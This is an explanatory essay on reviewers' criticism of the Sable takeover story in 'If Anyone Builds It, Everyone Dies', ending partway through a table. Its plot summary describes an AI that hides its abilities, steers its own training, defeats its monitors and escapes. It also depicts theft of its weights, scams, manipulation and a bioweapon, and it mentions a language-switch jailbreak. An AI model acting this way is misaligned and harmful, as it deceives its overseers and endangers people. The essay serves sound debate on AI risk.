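# The Criticism of the Sable Takeover Story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

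## What happens in the Sable story and what its authors wanted from it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book about the danger of artificial intelligence that Little, Brown published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about advanced AI years before today's AI companies existed, and Soares is its president. Part I argues that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like present methods. Part II, "One Extinction Scenario", is a short story in three chapters about an AI named Sable that escapes and takes over the world. Part III discusses the engineering problem and the industry's plans for solving it, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider hopeless, and calls for an international ban on further development.

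Part I makthe abstract argument about superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than any human at nearly every kind of prediction and planning. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) summarizes it briefly. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behavior line by line. They set up billions of numbers, called weights, and let an automatic procedure adjust them until the results are good, so nobody can look at the weights and work out what the system will do. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals, in the thin sense in which a chess program pursues a win. Those goals need not be the ones its makers had in mind. For example, evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but people crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would see little use in keeping humans around. If it came to a fight, Yudkowsky and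 Soares think humanity would do about as well as a cavalry regiment of 1825 against a modern army.

### From the laboratory to the end of the world

The story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable. Three features set Sable apart from earlier systems. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which AI in Context compiled for a film retelling the story, collects the book's wording on each. First, Sable has a long-term memory closer to a human's, so it can retain what it learns. Second, it performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law. The book compares this to 200,000 brains that share memories, rather than 200,000 people in conversation. Parallel scaling is the authors' invention, and critics dispute how realistic it is. Third, Sable speaks English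 but does most of its reasoning in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers, so Galvanic's staff can't simply read its thoughts as they could if it reasoned in words.

Galvanic tests its new model on a large set of hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unsolved when the book appeared. The run uses 200,000 GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, and lasts sixteen hours. Each chip produces a hundred vectors per second, for a total of more than a trillion. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to get through them.

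According to SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable uses only part of its capacity on the math problems and the rest to acquire knowledge and improve its own methods of thought. Within about an hour, those methods have changed enough to defeat Galvanic's safeguards. The company has trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen clever tricks that worked on earlier models. But the tricks depend on dangerous thoughts having a familiar form, and Sable's no longer do, so no alarm goes off.

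Sable then concludes that it could get more of what it wants without its constraints. It has no internet connection, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day based on its answers. It therefore solves a few of the problems in a way that will make this training strengthen the tendencies it wants its later copies to have. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention. The engineers are pleased with the results in the morning, and days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

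The copies on the customers' networks then begin to work together. They steal Sable's weights from Galvanic and get hold of about 2,000 GPUs, on which an unmonitored copy runs day and night and directs the others. Sable holds off on making itself smarter because it has an alignment problem of its own, a complication that many takeover stories lack. More training might change its goals, and it does not understand itself well enough to do the redesign by hand. Instead, it replaces Sable-mini, the smaller model that Galvanic is preparing for the general public, with a version of its own design. Once Galvanic releases Sable-mini, Sable has a presence in the lives of ordinary people everywhere.

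Over the following months, Sable gathers money and influence. It takes remote jobs under false identities, runs scams, befriends lonely people, sways lobbyists, supplies criminal groups with tools and promotes robotics research. According to SuperSummary, its main worry is that someone will build a competing AI. Sable sabotages rival companies but can't reach certain military laboratories, and this leads to the pandemic. It wants people too weak to build a rival, but for now it still needs them to run the power plants and datacenters it depends on.

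A narrow, obedient version of Sable designs a virus, and the outbreak looks like the fault of one misguided researcher. The infection is mild but causes cancers later. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that Sable knows humanity will turn to it for the cure. The world does, giving its GPUs over to Sable-mini, which works out treatments patient by patient. After six months a tenth of the population is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. A year later the cancers return, and robots replace those who die. After one more year, the narrator tells the reader directly that their AI doctor has diagnosed them with cancer.

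Sable becomes a superintelligence only after the pandemic. Kraus and SuperSummary both give this order, though the review in The Argument describes the virus as a superintelligence's work. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to write a smarter version of itself that keeps its memories and aims, and that version writes another. The superintelligence at the end of this chain invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and it covers the Earth with power plants whose waste heat boils the oceans. The authors think the superintelligence would probably kill the remaining humans on purpose, but they allow that people might die as a side effect of the construction. The planet becomes raw material for computers and space probes, and the probes travel to other stars, where they may destroy alien life before it develops a civilization.

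### An illustration with a forecast at the end

Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending of this plot, in which humanity loses to superintelligent AI if companies and countries keep racing to build it. In the coda that closes Part II, they tell the reader that the training techniques, Galvanic's precautions and Sable's strategies are all speculative, and that events are unlikely to go this way. Since this disclaimer is in the printed book, it can't be a later concession to critics. The Argument's reviewer, though exasperated by other aspects of the book, also noticed how careful they are to make this point.

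The authors repeat on the book's website, under *Resources for Part II*, that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and add that a longer book would have explored several. They explain that no such story should be treated as a forecast, because each detail may look plausible by itself, but the chance that all of them come true together shrinks quickly. If each of the ten steps in a story has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening as told.

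*Why did you pick this setup?* gives the authors' fullest explanation for including a story. It is meant to tie together the separate arguments of Part I and show how they could play out in a single course of events, because some people feel the danger more strongly once they have imagined one particular path to disaster. The authors add that ten stories or a hundred would have been more convincing, but they had neither the time nor the space. The story therefore serves partly to explain and partly to persuade. It is not evidence, and the authors agree that the arguments in Part I "are what ultimately carry the case".

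Several features of the plot are storytelling choices rather than claims about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares are uncertain when superintelligence will arrive. They started the story as soon as possible because a later date would have meant inventing more of the history in between, with more chances to be wrong. They also sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces AIs with more general intelligence than any before. In another, progress stalls for years and people decide the boom was hype, and then someone finds the missing idea. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch its faults as they appear, and on an otherwise ordinary day the world passes the point at which AIs acting together could push humanity aside.

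The authors also chose the story's pace. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls the story "especially slow and comprehensible" compared with other plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from its opening pages to the superintelligence of its last chapter. The authors think such leaps happen in reality, and mention the morning in 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb, but a leap would have made the story less believable. For a similar reason, they call the story they chose "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of strange details that no reader would accept in fiction, much as a listener in 1925 would have struggled to believe an honest account of social media.

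They made Galvanic fairly careful for a related reason. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have attributed Sable's success to the authors' cynicism about AI companies. Galvanic's precautions give Sable something to overcome. The authors believe that the most reckless real companies would do much worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the last of the three chapters most seriously, though readers may find it the most fantastic. On the book's website they describe the ending as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They therefore believe a superintelligence could build the self-copying factories and boil the oceans. They don't make the same claim for the lonely friends and false freelancers of the middle chapter.

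### The outcome and the path to it

All of this relies on a distinction between predicting where events will end and predicting how they will get there. The book gives the example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Anybody can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can say where each molecule will go. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses chess as another example. A person who plays Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player, cannot predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as Stockfish does. But it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win, and it becomes easier as the program improves.

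These comparisons support the distinction for different reasons. Ice melts because almost every arrangement its molecules could drift into is a melted one, so nothing has to aim at that result. Stockfish wins because it searches for a reply to each of its opponent's moves that leads back to victory. The book needs both kinds of reasoning. It reasons as in the ice example when it claims that nearly all pathways have the same endpoint, and as in the chess example when it claims that a smarter AI will more reliably reach whatever it was steering toward. The chess comparison also assumes that the AI is much the stronger player and that its goal is incompatible with ours. A reader who accepts both assumptions can be confident of the result without knowing the moves, but the reasons to accept them are in Part I, not in the comparison.

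The distinction also explains why the authors repeatedly list several things Sable could do and put little weight on which one worked. In SuperSummary's account of the middle chapter, Sable obtains its own weights by one of several possible means. It gets computing power through some combination of theft, fraud, blackmail and the diversion of other people's machines. It pursues access to biological laboratories through people, money and software at once. Showing that one of these routes would fail doesn't show that Sable would be stopped, because the others remain. The authors say in their notes on the setup that the story "arbitrarily follows one route among many".

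Suppose again that there are ten steps, and that any single route through a step has an even chance of success. With one route per step, Sable gets through all ten about one time in a thousand. With three independent routes per step it succeeds about 26 percent of the time, and with five about 73 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the book is right to rely on Sable having a variety of options, and that the variety has to be large. But the reasoning works only if the routes fail independently, and a monitor that could follow Sable's thoughts would close most of them together.

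The book lets Sable past that monitor on the first night. The plot is weaker here, because Sable has fewer ways to succeed before it escapes than after. Its escape depends on its thinking changing, within hours and during a single run, into a form that Galvanic's safeguards do not recognize. The authors answer doubts about that night with three alternative openings on the website, and they invite readers who remain unpersuaded to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

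## Why reviewers found the story less persuasive than the argument

Scott Alexander reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in September 2025, a few days before it went on sale. He shares the authors' worry but is less confident. At the start of the review, reprinted in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), he counts himself among those who see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance that AI turns catastrophically against humanity, and who favor modest steps such as keeping AI companies honest and studying how AIs form goals. He guesses that MIRI's figure is 95 to 99 percent. In her mostly negative Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier mentions him as one of the bloggers who recommend the book to general readers despite such differences.

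Most of his praise goes to Part I. In passages quoted on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Hollywood* page, he says the book does "a remarkably good job" of explaining how an AI could end up with aims its makers never intended. He retells the parable of Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep people chatting. Once it is powerful enough to choose, it prefers artificial chat partners or strings of nonsense text. He has less patience with the last chapter of Part I, which explains how an AI could get onto the internet or into a factory if people tried to prevent it. Companies now compete to give AIs access to both, so he thinks the only reasonable answer to that old worry is "lol".

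Alexander dislikes the Sable story, which sounds to him like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He doesn't call it the weakest part of the book, and he isn't sure how much of the problem is bad storytelling and how much comes from assumptions about AI that he doesn't share. He compares it with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI takeover, published in April 2025, that he helped write. He joined that project because he thought its team had learned to tell stories about superintelligence that didn't sound like bad science fiction. He accepts that any such story will sound like some kind of science fiction, but he wants the kind in which everything seems oddly normal once the reader has accepted the technology, more like *The Martian* than *Star Wars*. He is judging a rival story against his own work, though readers can check his reasons for themselves.

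One reason is the story's use of parallel scaling, which Alexander calls a deus ex machina. It makes a single AI dangerous in one night, whereas he would otherwise expect many competing AIs to improve over several years. He writes that if the authors think such a technique is likely, this is their real disagreement with everyone else and they should spend more time defending it. If they don't, he can't see why they included it except "to rig the game in their favor".

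His other reason is the number of twists. The sixteen-hour deadline, the stolen cryptocurrency, the secret copy, the AI boyfriends and the virus each give readers another chance to decide that the story sounds crazy. Alexander describes *AI 2027* as "a boring story" by comparison, which he means as praise.

He offers two guesses about why the authors wrote the story this way. The first is that they expect a single AI to "wake up" and become dangerous before anyone can study it. He has argued with them about this before and still doesn't understand why they believe it. The second is that they have been debating for so long that they are still answering the skeptics of 2005, who were sure nobody would be foolish enough to put an AI in charge of anything important. That would explain why Sable has to gain power through hacking and disease, even though people might simply have given it power.

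Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who defends the book, concedes much of this second point. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he reports that several people find it absurd that Sable needs a virus, because in reality we would probably put the AI in charge voluntarily. He thinks the authors made takeover harder for Sable to make the story more convincing. This agrees with their own explanation of why Galvanic is careful, since an AI that can beat a careful company can presumably beat a careless one.

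That reasoning is sound, but it makes the story harder to believe, because Sable needs a countermove for every obstacle and each countermove gives readers another thing to doubt. Sable has to tamper with its own training only because Galvanic is watching it and keeping it off the internet. A sloppier company would have made the plot duller but more believable to a reader like Alexander.

### Fiction in place of evidence

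Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) have a different objection. They argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables where it should offer evidence. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and open the essay by noting that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they too have a stake in the question. Nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and Part II is entirely fiction. In the chapter on why AIs would end up with the wrong goals, the three reviewers count about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on Mink, the chatbot that Alexander enjoyed, but find "effectively zero empirical research" on real AIs.

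Barnett and his co-authors say it would be unreasonable to demand a real hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AIs. The book's website lists six cases of real misbehavior, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, so these cases are poor evidence that AIs have alien drives.

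*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a response on the forum LessWrong, goes through the book chapter by chapter. In chapters 3 to 6, the authors argue that AIs will pursue goals, that the goals will not be the intended ones, and that the AIs will win the resulting conflict. In the three later chapters about Sable, they explore only how the AIs might win. This description of the book's structure is right, and the authors say that the story is not evidence. But it doesn't help much if the earlier chapters are also short of evidence, because the same complaint then applies to them.

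Part II is "unfalsifiable" in one respect. The authors say in advance that events will probably go differently, so no outcome could show the story to be mistaken. That is normal for an illustration, and it does no harm as long as something else in the book can be tested. Barnett and his colleagues think nothing else in it can be tested. They find the story and the argument unpersuasive for the same reason, and do not consider the story the weaker of the two.

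### What other readers made of Part II

According to Mowshowitz's summary of his review, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that rogue AI is a real possibility, that nobody knows how to make AIs reliably behave, and that governments should worry more than they do. But he does not care for the story or its colloquial description of its AI. *The end is nigh*, a review in The Spectator, calls the argument urgent but "not well developed", and summarizes Part II in two sentences with a joking spoiler alert for its "mega-cancer".

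Other complaints are about the whole book. In its headline, Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should be a wake-up call but is unfortunately "such a chore to read". Reviewers also disagree about which parts are well written. Mowshowitz reports that Kelsey Piper found the writing weak in the first half and stronger in the second, while Timothy Lee, who doubts the book's main arguments, liked the first few chapters best.

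Reviewers from outside the field were also divided. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* describes the book as mostly the simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case that the reviewer wanted. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment that the book didn't explain in detail how modern AIs work and why they might be dangerous.

The filmmakers at AI in Context wanted the story to work, but they still changed it when they retold it in a 40-minute video. They had two main reasons: they needed a simpler story to leave room for the book's core arguments, and they wanted Sable to be closer to current AI systems. They say the book gives Sable several abilities that the most powerful models of the day lacked, though models could plausibly gain them within a few years. The second reason, unlike the first, suggests that even sympathetic readers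 thought Sable was too far from the AIs their audience knew.

Buck Shlegeris, who researches ways to get safe work out of AIs that nobody can fully trust, disagrees with nearly all of these reviewers. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he calls the story "solid" and considers the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. He would skip Part III, which he found somewhere between okay and awful.

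He has two reservations about the story, though neither troubles him much. Galvanic is supposed to be very responsible, but it neglects precautions he would take himself with a team of ten. He also thinks engineers would, for practical reasons, increase the number of machines gradually instead of all at once. The first objection goes away if one reads the story as being about a real company that isn't impressively cautious, and he expects that such a company would probably have failed even with a more gradual increase.

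Shlegeris thinks the story works better than the argument, though he is not persuaded by the book's thesis. He has sympathy for the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he expects the world to have changed by the time anyone can build one. By then, he thinks, researchers will have spent years with powerful AIs and seen them misbehave, which will give people many chances to reduce the risk. Sable arrives in a world much like the present one, so the story illustrates only the part of the case that he finds plausible.

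The criticism of Part II is therefore common but not unanimous. It comes mainly from people who already knew the debate, although the authors wrote for newcomers. Shlegeris admits he isn't good at predicting how ordinary readers will respond. Alexander's remark about twists is a guess about those readers, and so is the authors' belief that a slow, difficult takeover is easier to accept than a quick one. None of them tested the story on readers who were new to the subject.

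### Strangeness and drama

The most direct reply to Alexander comes from Raemon, a LessWrong writer, in *The title is reasonable* (2025). Raemon quotes the line about unnecessary drama and says it is unclear what Alexander expected a story about real superintelligence to look like. In Raemon's view, the authors "bent over backwards" to write one of the least fantastic stories in which a superintelligence does anything at all, avoiding technologies that have no existing examples. The story's AI improves about as fast as it would if current trends continued, and for much the same reasons, namely better algorithms and more computing power.

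Raemon then argues more broadly, citing an essay by Holden Karnofsky, that every view of the future is wild. Trends that have held for hundreds of years may suddenly stop for reasons nobody can name, or they may continue and produce results our intuitions haven't prepared us for. Either way, no moderate position lets a person avoid believing something that sounds crazy.

This is a good answer to somebody who rejects the Sable story because it is strange. The boiling oceans of the last chapter are strange, but that alone doesn't make them unlikely. Alexander, however, had already granted that anything in this genre will sound like science fiction. His complaint was that the story has more drama than it needs, and a strange outcome doesn't require dramatic events leading up to it. He expected something more like *AI 2027*, which also has a superintelligence but, he thinks, manages without the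 wild twists.

To answer Alexander, Raemon would have to show that the Sable story needed its plot twists. The authors' website suggests that it didn't. It describes an alternative opening in which AI spreads gradually through the economy, with no breakthrough and no escape, which is close to the story Alexander says he prefers. The authors could have written that story but chose a more eventful one.

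Raemon responds better to the other half of Alexander's doubt, which is about assumptions. If Sable's progress only continues current trends, then parallel scaling is less of a cheat than Alexander supposes. But this depends on how AI improves, which arguments about fiction can't settle.

### Whether the argument needs the story

Marcus objects that the story relies on too many improbable events, a problem that better storytelling wouldn't fix. In his summary, the AI decides to make biological weapons, it blackmails everyone in its way, everyone gives in, and the authorities never notice. He argues that a long enough series of such events is very unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that Sable's success doesn't depend on every one of these events, because it has backups, and that the story doesn't assume that nobody suspects anything. Raemon also admires the backups.

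Some arithmetic shows what each side has right. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured anything of the kind. Take the earlier example of ten steps at 80 percent each, in which one exact path works about 11 percent of the time. Now suppose that there are five such paths, and that the failure of one makes no difference to the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.43

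or about 43 percent. Marcus is therefore right that the story as told is improbable, but it doesn't follow that its ending is.

Still, 43 percent is far below the near-certainty in the book's title. On these assumptions, it would take 21 independent paths to pass 90 percent. The philosopher William MacAskill points out a similar gap in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His opponent had argued that a hopeful view also rests on many assumptions, and that nobody should be more than 90 percent sure of all of them together, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill answers that the book argues for more than a 10 percent chance of ruin. Both are right, since a 10 percent risk of extinction would be a very good reason to stop but is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

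The assumption that the paths are independent may also be wrong. If all five begin with the same step, such as getting past a monitor that reads the AI's thoughts, and that step has a 30 percent chance of success, the total chance of success cannot exceed 30 percent, however many paths there are. A failed attempt might also alert people and close the other paths, or the AI might learn from it and do better next time.

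More importantly, all the steps depend on how capable the AI is. A more capable AI is better at every one of them, so the chances rise and fall together. Small changes in the chance per step then have an enormous effect:

| Chance of success at each of ten steps | One exact path | At least one of five independent paths |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% | 43% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |

A reader's place in this table depends on how capable they imagine the AI to be, from somewhat better than a skilled criminal, near the top, to outclassing people as Stockfish outclasses chess players, near the bottom. Readers at either end will learn little from arguing about whether Sable could really have bribed a laboratory or stolen the computing power it needed. They disagree about how large the gap in ability would be and whether the AI would want to use it against us, which are the subjects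 of Part I. A reader can therefore reject every event in Part II and still accept the conclusion of the abstract argument.

The story does help the argument in one way, by showing that at least one path exists. Some people find it hard to see how a computer program could kill anybody, and may reasonably want an example before they believe it. If every example the book's supporters could think of needed an invented technique like parallel scaling, that would be a reason to suspect that the easier paths don't exist.

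Alexander doesn't suspect this. He thinks people would give AIs control of the economy because it made economic sense, without the AIs needing a virus or a midnight escape. If he is right, a takeover would be easier than the story suggests, and his criticism of the plot makes the danger seem greater. Yet he is much more hopeful than the authors. In the slower story he prefers, AI companies have some time to examine their systems and catch the dangerous ones early, whereas Galvanic has a single night.

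## Whether the takeover depends on an unlikely jump in ability

Galvanic has only one night because Sable is so much more capable than earlier models. Researchers call a jump well above the earlier trend a discontinuity. Progress can be fast without one. If a technology has doubled in power every month for years, it is improving very fast, but the next doubling is expected.

Raemon defended the story by arguing that Sable improves about as fast as AI would if current trends continued. In the comments under *The title is reasonable*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who works with Shlegeris, replied that current trends don't imply a jump as large as Sable's. He finds *AI 2027* more believable than the Sable story, although he puts the pace of *AI 2027* among the fastest 20 percent of the futures he expects.

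### Greenblatt's five objections

Greenblatt's first objection is that Galvanic badly underrates its own AI. The engineers are impressed when Sable proves some modest theorems, though it could easily have proved the Riemann hypothesis. A company could be this wrong only if ability had jumped since the last model, or if each generation of models had hidden more of its ability than the one before.

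He also finds it strange that the world of the story has changed so little. Sable is at least as capable as top human experts, so slightly weaker AIs should already have been doing many kinds of useful work, perhaps including safety research. To illustrate how useful such AI would be, he estimates that Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis for about $3 million, assuming a GPU costs $2 to $4 an hour.

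That figure is too low for the whole run. Sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs is 3.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.4 million to $12.8 million at his prices. His estimate would be about right if the proof took between a quarter and a half of the run, which is possible because Sable spends only part of its capacity on math. The correction hardly affects his point, because if each vector is worth one English word, Galvanic still pays less than $1,000 for each of Sable's fourteen thousand years of thought.

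His third objection is that parallel scaling works at full strength as soon as it appears. He would expect engineers to find a version that works a little before one that works very well, and to use the weaker version because even a small gain is worth having. Fourth, Galvanic makes no serious effort to measure what Sable can do before releasing it, and doesn't study parallel scaling on fewer machines first. Fifth, no other AI does anything important, although he would expect several to be at about Sable's level. Sable's sabotage of rival companies explains why nobody catches up after its escape, but not why nobody was close before.

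Most of these five points would follow from a single jump in ability. If a new technique arrived at full strength, Galvanic would be surprised, its rivals would be behind, and the world would have had no time to change. Only the missing tests would need another explanation, such as careless management. A reader who accepts the jump therefore has little reason to object to the rest.

Greenblatt's rough guess puts the story in the top 15 percent of possible futures for discontinuity in AI progress, and *AI 2027* in the top 35 percent. By that guess, about one future in seven contains a jump in ability at least as large as Sable's. That makes the story unlikely, but hardly the deus ex machina that Alexander's review describes, and Greenblatt says he isn't calling it impossible. He also grants that a story with few other AIs is simpler and easier to write, and considers that a reasonable choice.

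### Smooth trends and uneven steps

This assessment surprised Raemon, who replied that the smooth lines on graphs of AI progress are made up of many separate advances of uneven size. Raemon sees parallel scaling as the kind of advance a company might well try and get to work, and compares it to the arrival of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The story could instead have used an invented change to the AI's basic design, similar to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. But general readers would have found that harder to follow and more like magic.

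Raemon adds that once a new method works on a small scale, companies usually at least double the computing power they use for it. After a few such increases, ability will sometimes grow by more than the safeguards can handle. It is hard to predict when this will happen, especially with many companies scaling up at once.

Greenblatt roughly agreed with all of this. But he expected the first version of parallel scaling to be poor, and thought engineers would have to tune and study it before using it on a large scale. He thought progress might still be fast and dangerous, but that a large jump nobody knows about would be less likely.

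The number of steps matters because each one gives the engineers another chance to notice a problem with their AI. Suppose Galvanic first tries parallel scaling on 1,000 chips, and each larger run gives it a 20 percent chance of noticing that something is wrong. Doubling the number of chips each time would take eight more runs to reach 200,000, with an 83 percent chance of noticing at least once. Multiplying by ten would take three more runs, with a 49 percent chance. Going straight to 200,000 would give it only the 20 percent chance from a single run. These numbers are invented, and the chances would be lower if the AI got better at hiding as it grew. Still, repeated doubling would give Galvanic far more warning than it gets in the book.

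Raemon also replies that the story has no dates. If it takes place ten years from now, its progress is much slower than that of *AI 2027*, and a large advance late on an exponential curve may simply fit the trend. A later date helps explain the size of the jump, but it makes the unchanged world harder to explain, because after ten more years of improving AI, Galvanic's surroundings should look even less like the present.

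### The comparison with AI 2027

Raemon doesn't think the Sable story and *AI 2027* are as different as Greenblatt suggests. Both end with an AI that makes itself far smarter and sets off to conquer the universe. Raemon argues that *AI 2027* would sound about as outlandish as the Sable story if it had given more details.

Raemon thinks the main difference between the Sable story and *AI 2027* is how the AI gets its power. In *AI 2027*, people willingly hand over much of it because they want the economic benefits and believe they are in a race with China, while Sable has to take it. Raemon accepts that a voluntary handover may be more likely, since it is easier and could happen sooner. Like Mowshowitz, though, Raemon defends the extra obstacles Sable faces as a way to make the book's case.

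This is a fair explanation of the drama, but it doesn't explain the jump, which makes Sable's task easier by getting it past Galvanic's alarms before anyone knows what it can do. If the authors had wanted to give humanity every advantage, they would have given Galvanic some warning.

### Collier's review and Sable's first night

In Asterisk, Clara Collier extends the objection to the whole book, which she argues relies on fast takeoff, the belief that AI will go rapidly and sharply from below human ability to above it on most intellectual tasks. She finds two sentences about fast takeoff in the introduction and no defense of it anywhere. Yet Part III claims that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, or giving it the aims its makers intend. Collier thinks this claim fails if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AIs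 to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and she says they have spent plenty of time there. After seeing an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

Other writers have made the argument that she finds missing from the book. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly, before the world is prepared. But he expects it to come from a new paradigm rather than from today's language models, so his argument wouldn't directly support a story about a scaled-up successor to those models.

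Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Her review had treated fast takeoff as part of an "intelligence explosion", or "FOOM", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and gets better at doing so. Harms points out that no such explosion happens in the story until Sable has already won. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately limited Sable's self-improvement to show that their case doesn't require an explosion. Harms adds that continuous progress needn't be slow, since the forecasters behind *AI 2027* predicted an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends.

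Harms also denies that the book's case depends on a single dominant AI. He quotes a passage where Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences" waiting for the right day to act together. Mowshowitz argues in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that several equally powerful AIs would make matters worse, because competition leaves less room for error and less to spend on safety.

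In the comments, Clara Collier conceded that "FOOM" had been too extreme a word, but she still argued that the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier AIs. As evidence, she points to Sable's first night. During the run, it changes itself to become a better reasoner, which no earlier model mentioned in the book could do. It also makes an escape plan that works and develops a way of thinking that its makers did not anticipate and cannot read.

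One commenter objected to several details of her account. The book mentions that AIs had been caught thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, so Sable isn't the first to have such thoughts. Galvanic's engineers built the system of reasoning in vectors, and Sable only developed new concepts within it. Three technical advances separate Sable from earlier models, and the commenter thinks real generations of models can differ by about as much. The commenter suggests that one could at most object that the story is around the 80th percentile of weirdness, given current trends. That is close to Greenblatt's top 15 percent. The book's critics and defenders may therefore roughly agree on how unusual the jump is, and disagree mainly about how much depends on it.

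Collier then argued that what people have learned from existing AIs should help to contain Sable if it only does more of what those AIs already do. If those lessons don't help, in Collier's view, Sable must be very different, and the story contains the discontinuity after all.

The book's answer, which the commenter quotes, is that a safeguard may fail because an AI's thoughts take a new form, even if they aren't much cleverer. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around the training by asking in Portuguese. Similarly, an alarm that reacts to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts would miss thoughts about electricity. Another commenter adds that an update could scramble an AI's reasoning enough to defeat a monitor without making the AI any more capable.

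This deals with half of the dilemma by showing that a monitor can fail without a jump in ability. But the chatbots that answered in Portuguese were too weak to take over anything, so people could discover the fault and learn from it. For Sable to escape, the monitor has to fail when the AI is able to exploit the failure, and people must not have learned enough from earlier failures to prevent it. A sudden jump makes that combination much more likely.

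### What gradual progress would change

Harms thinks humanity gets only one try even if progress is gradual. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he compares a superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Earlier space missions have taught engineers much that would help them deflect it, but they would still have only one chance, because failure would kill everyone. He agrees that studying weaker AIs is useful, but he regards it as practice on an easier problem and isn't sure how closely the first dangerous AI will resemble earlier ones.

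The LessWrong question *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects similar objections from Collier, Shlegeris, MacAskill and others. MacAskill quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing useful from failures before it. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often treats these two claims as one. MacAskill adds that people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence alone, because they could align an AI slightly below human level, use its help to align a slightly better one, and continue from there.

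Greenblatt's main disagreement with the book is much the same. In a comment under *The title is reasonable*, he guesses that most of the risk would disappear if more than 100,000 capable AIs each did the equivalent of 20 years of alignment work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had doubted that companies could get that much work from their AIs without slowing down or pausing, but he was responding to an earlier figure about fifty times larger. Greenblatt admitted that he might have underestimated how hard it is for alignment research to keep up with rising ability, and expected to raise his estimate of the danger. He still thinks the risk would be substantially lower if ability rose more gradually.

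Several replies to the LessWrong question place the discontinuity elsewhere. One commenter argues that AIs may plot in secret for several generations while their makers believe the training is working, and that the makers would find out only when they run the first version able to take over. Another mentions the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost after its rubber seals got too cold before launch. Temperature changes smoothly, but a seal either holds the gas in or lets it out.

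A smooth rise in ability can lead to a sudden disaster, so the abstract argument doesn't need a jump like Sable's. But it does need weaker AIs to hide their aims so well that people learn too little from them in time. That is possible, but it is another assumption, and it makes the near-certainty in the book's title harder to justify. Collier says in her comments that the book's case may be plausible without a jump in ability, but that she can't see how it would be certain. One of the book's defenders agreed that it does not establish certainty.

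### A Sable more like current models

The film retelling offers a partial test of how much the story depends on its invented technology. In their list of differences from the book, the filmmakers at AI in Context explain three changes that bring Sable closer to current AIs:

| The book's Sable | The film's Sable | Effect on the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel scaling turns 200,000 chips into one mind | It runs as many separate copies | No new technique has to work fully at once |
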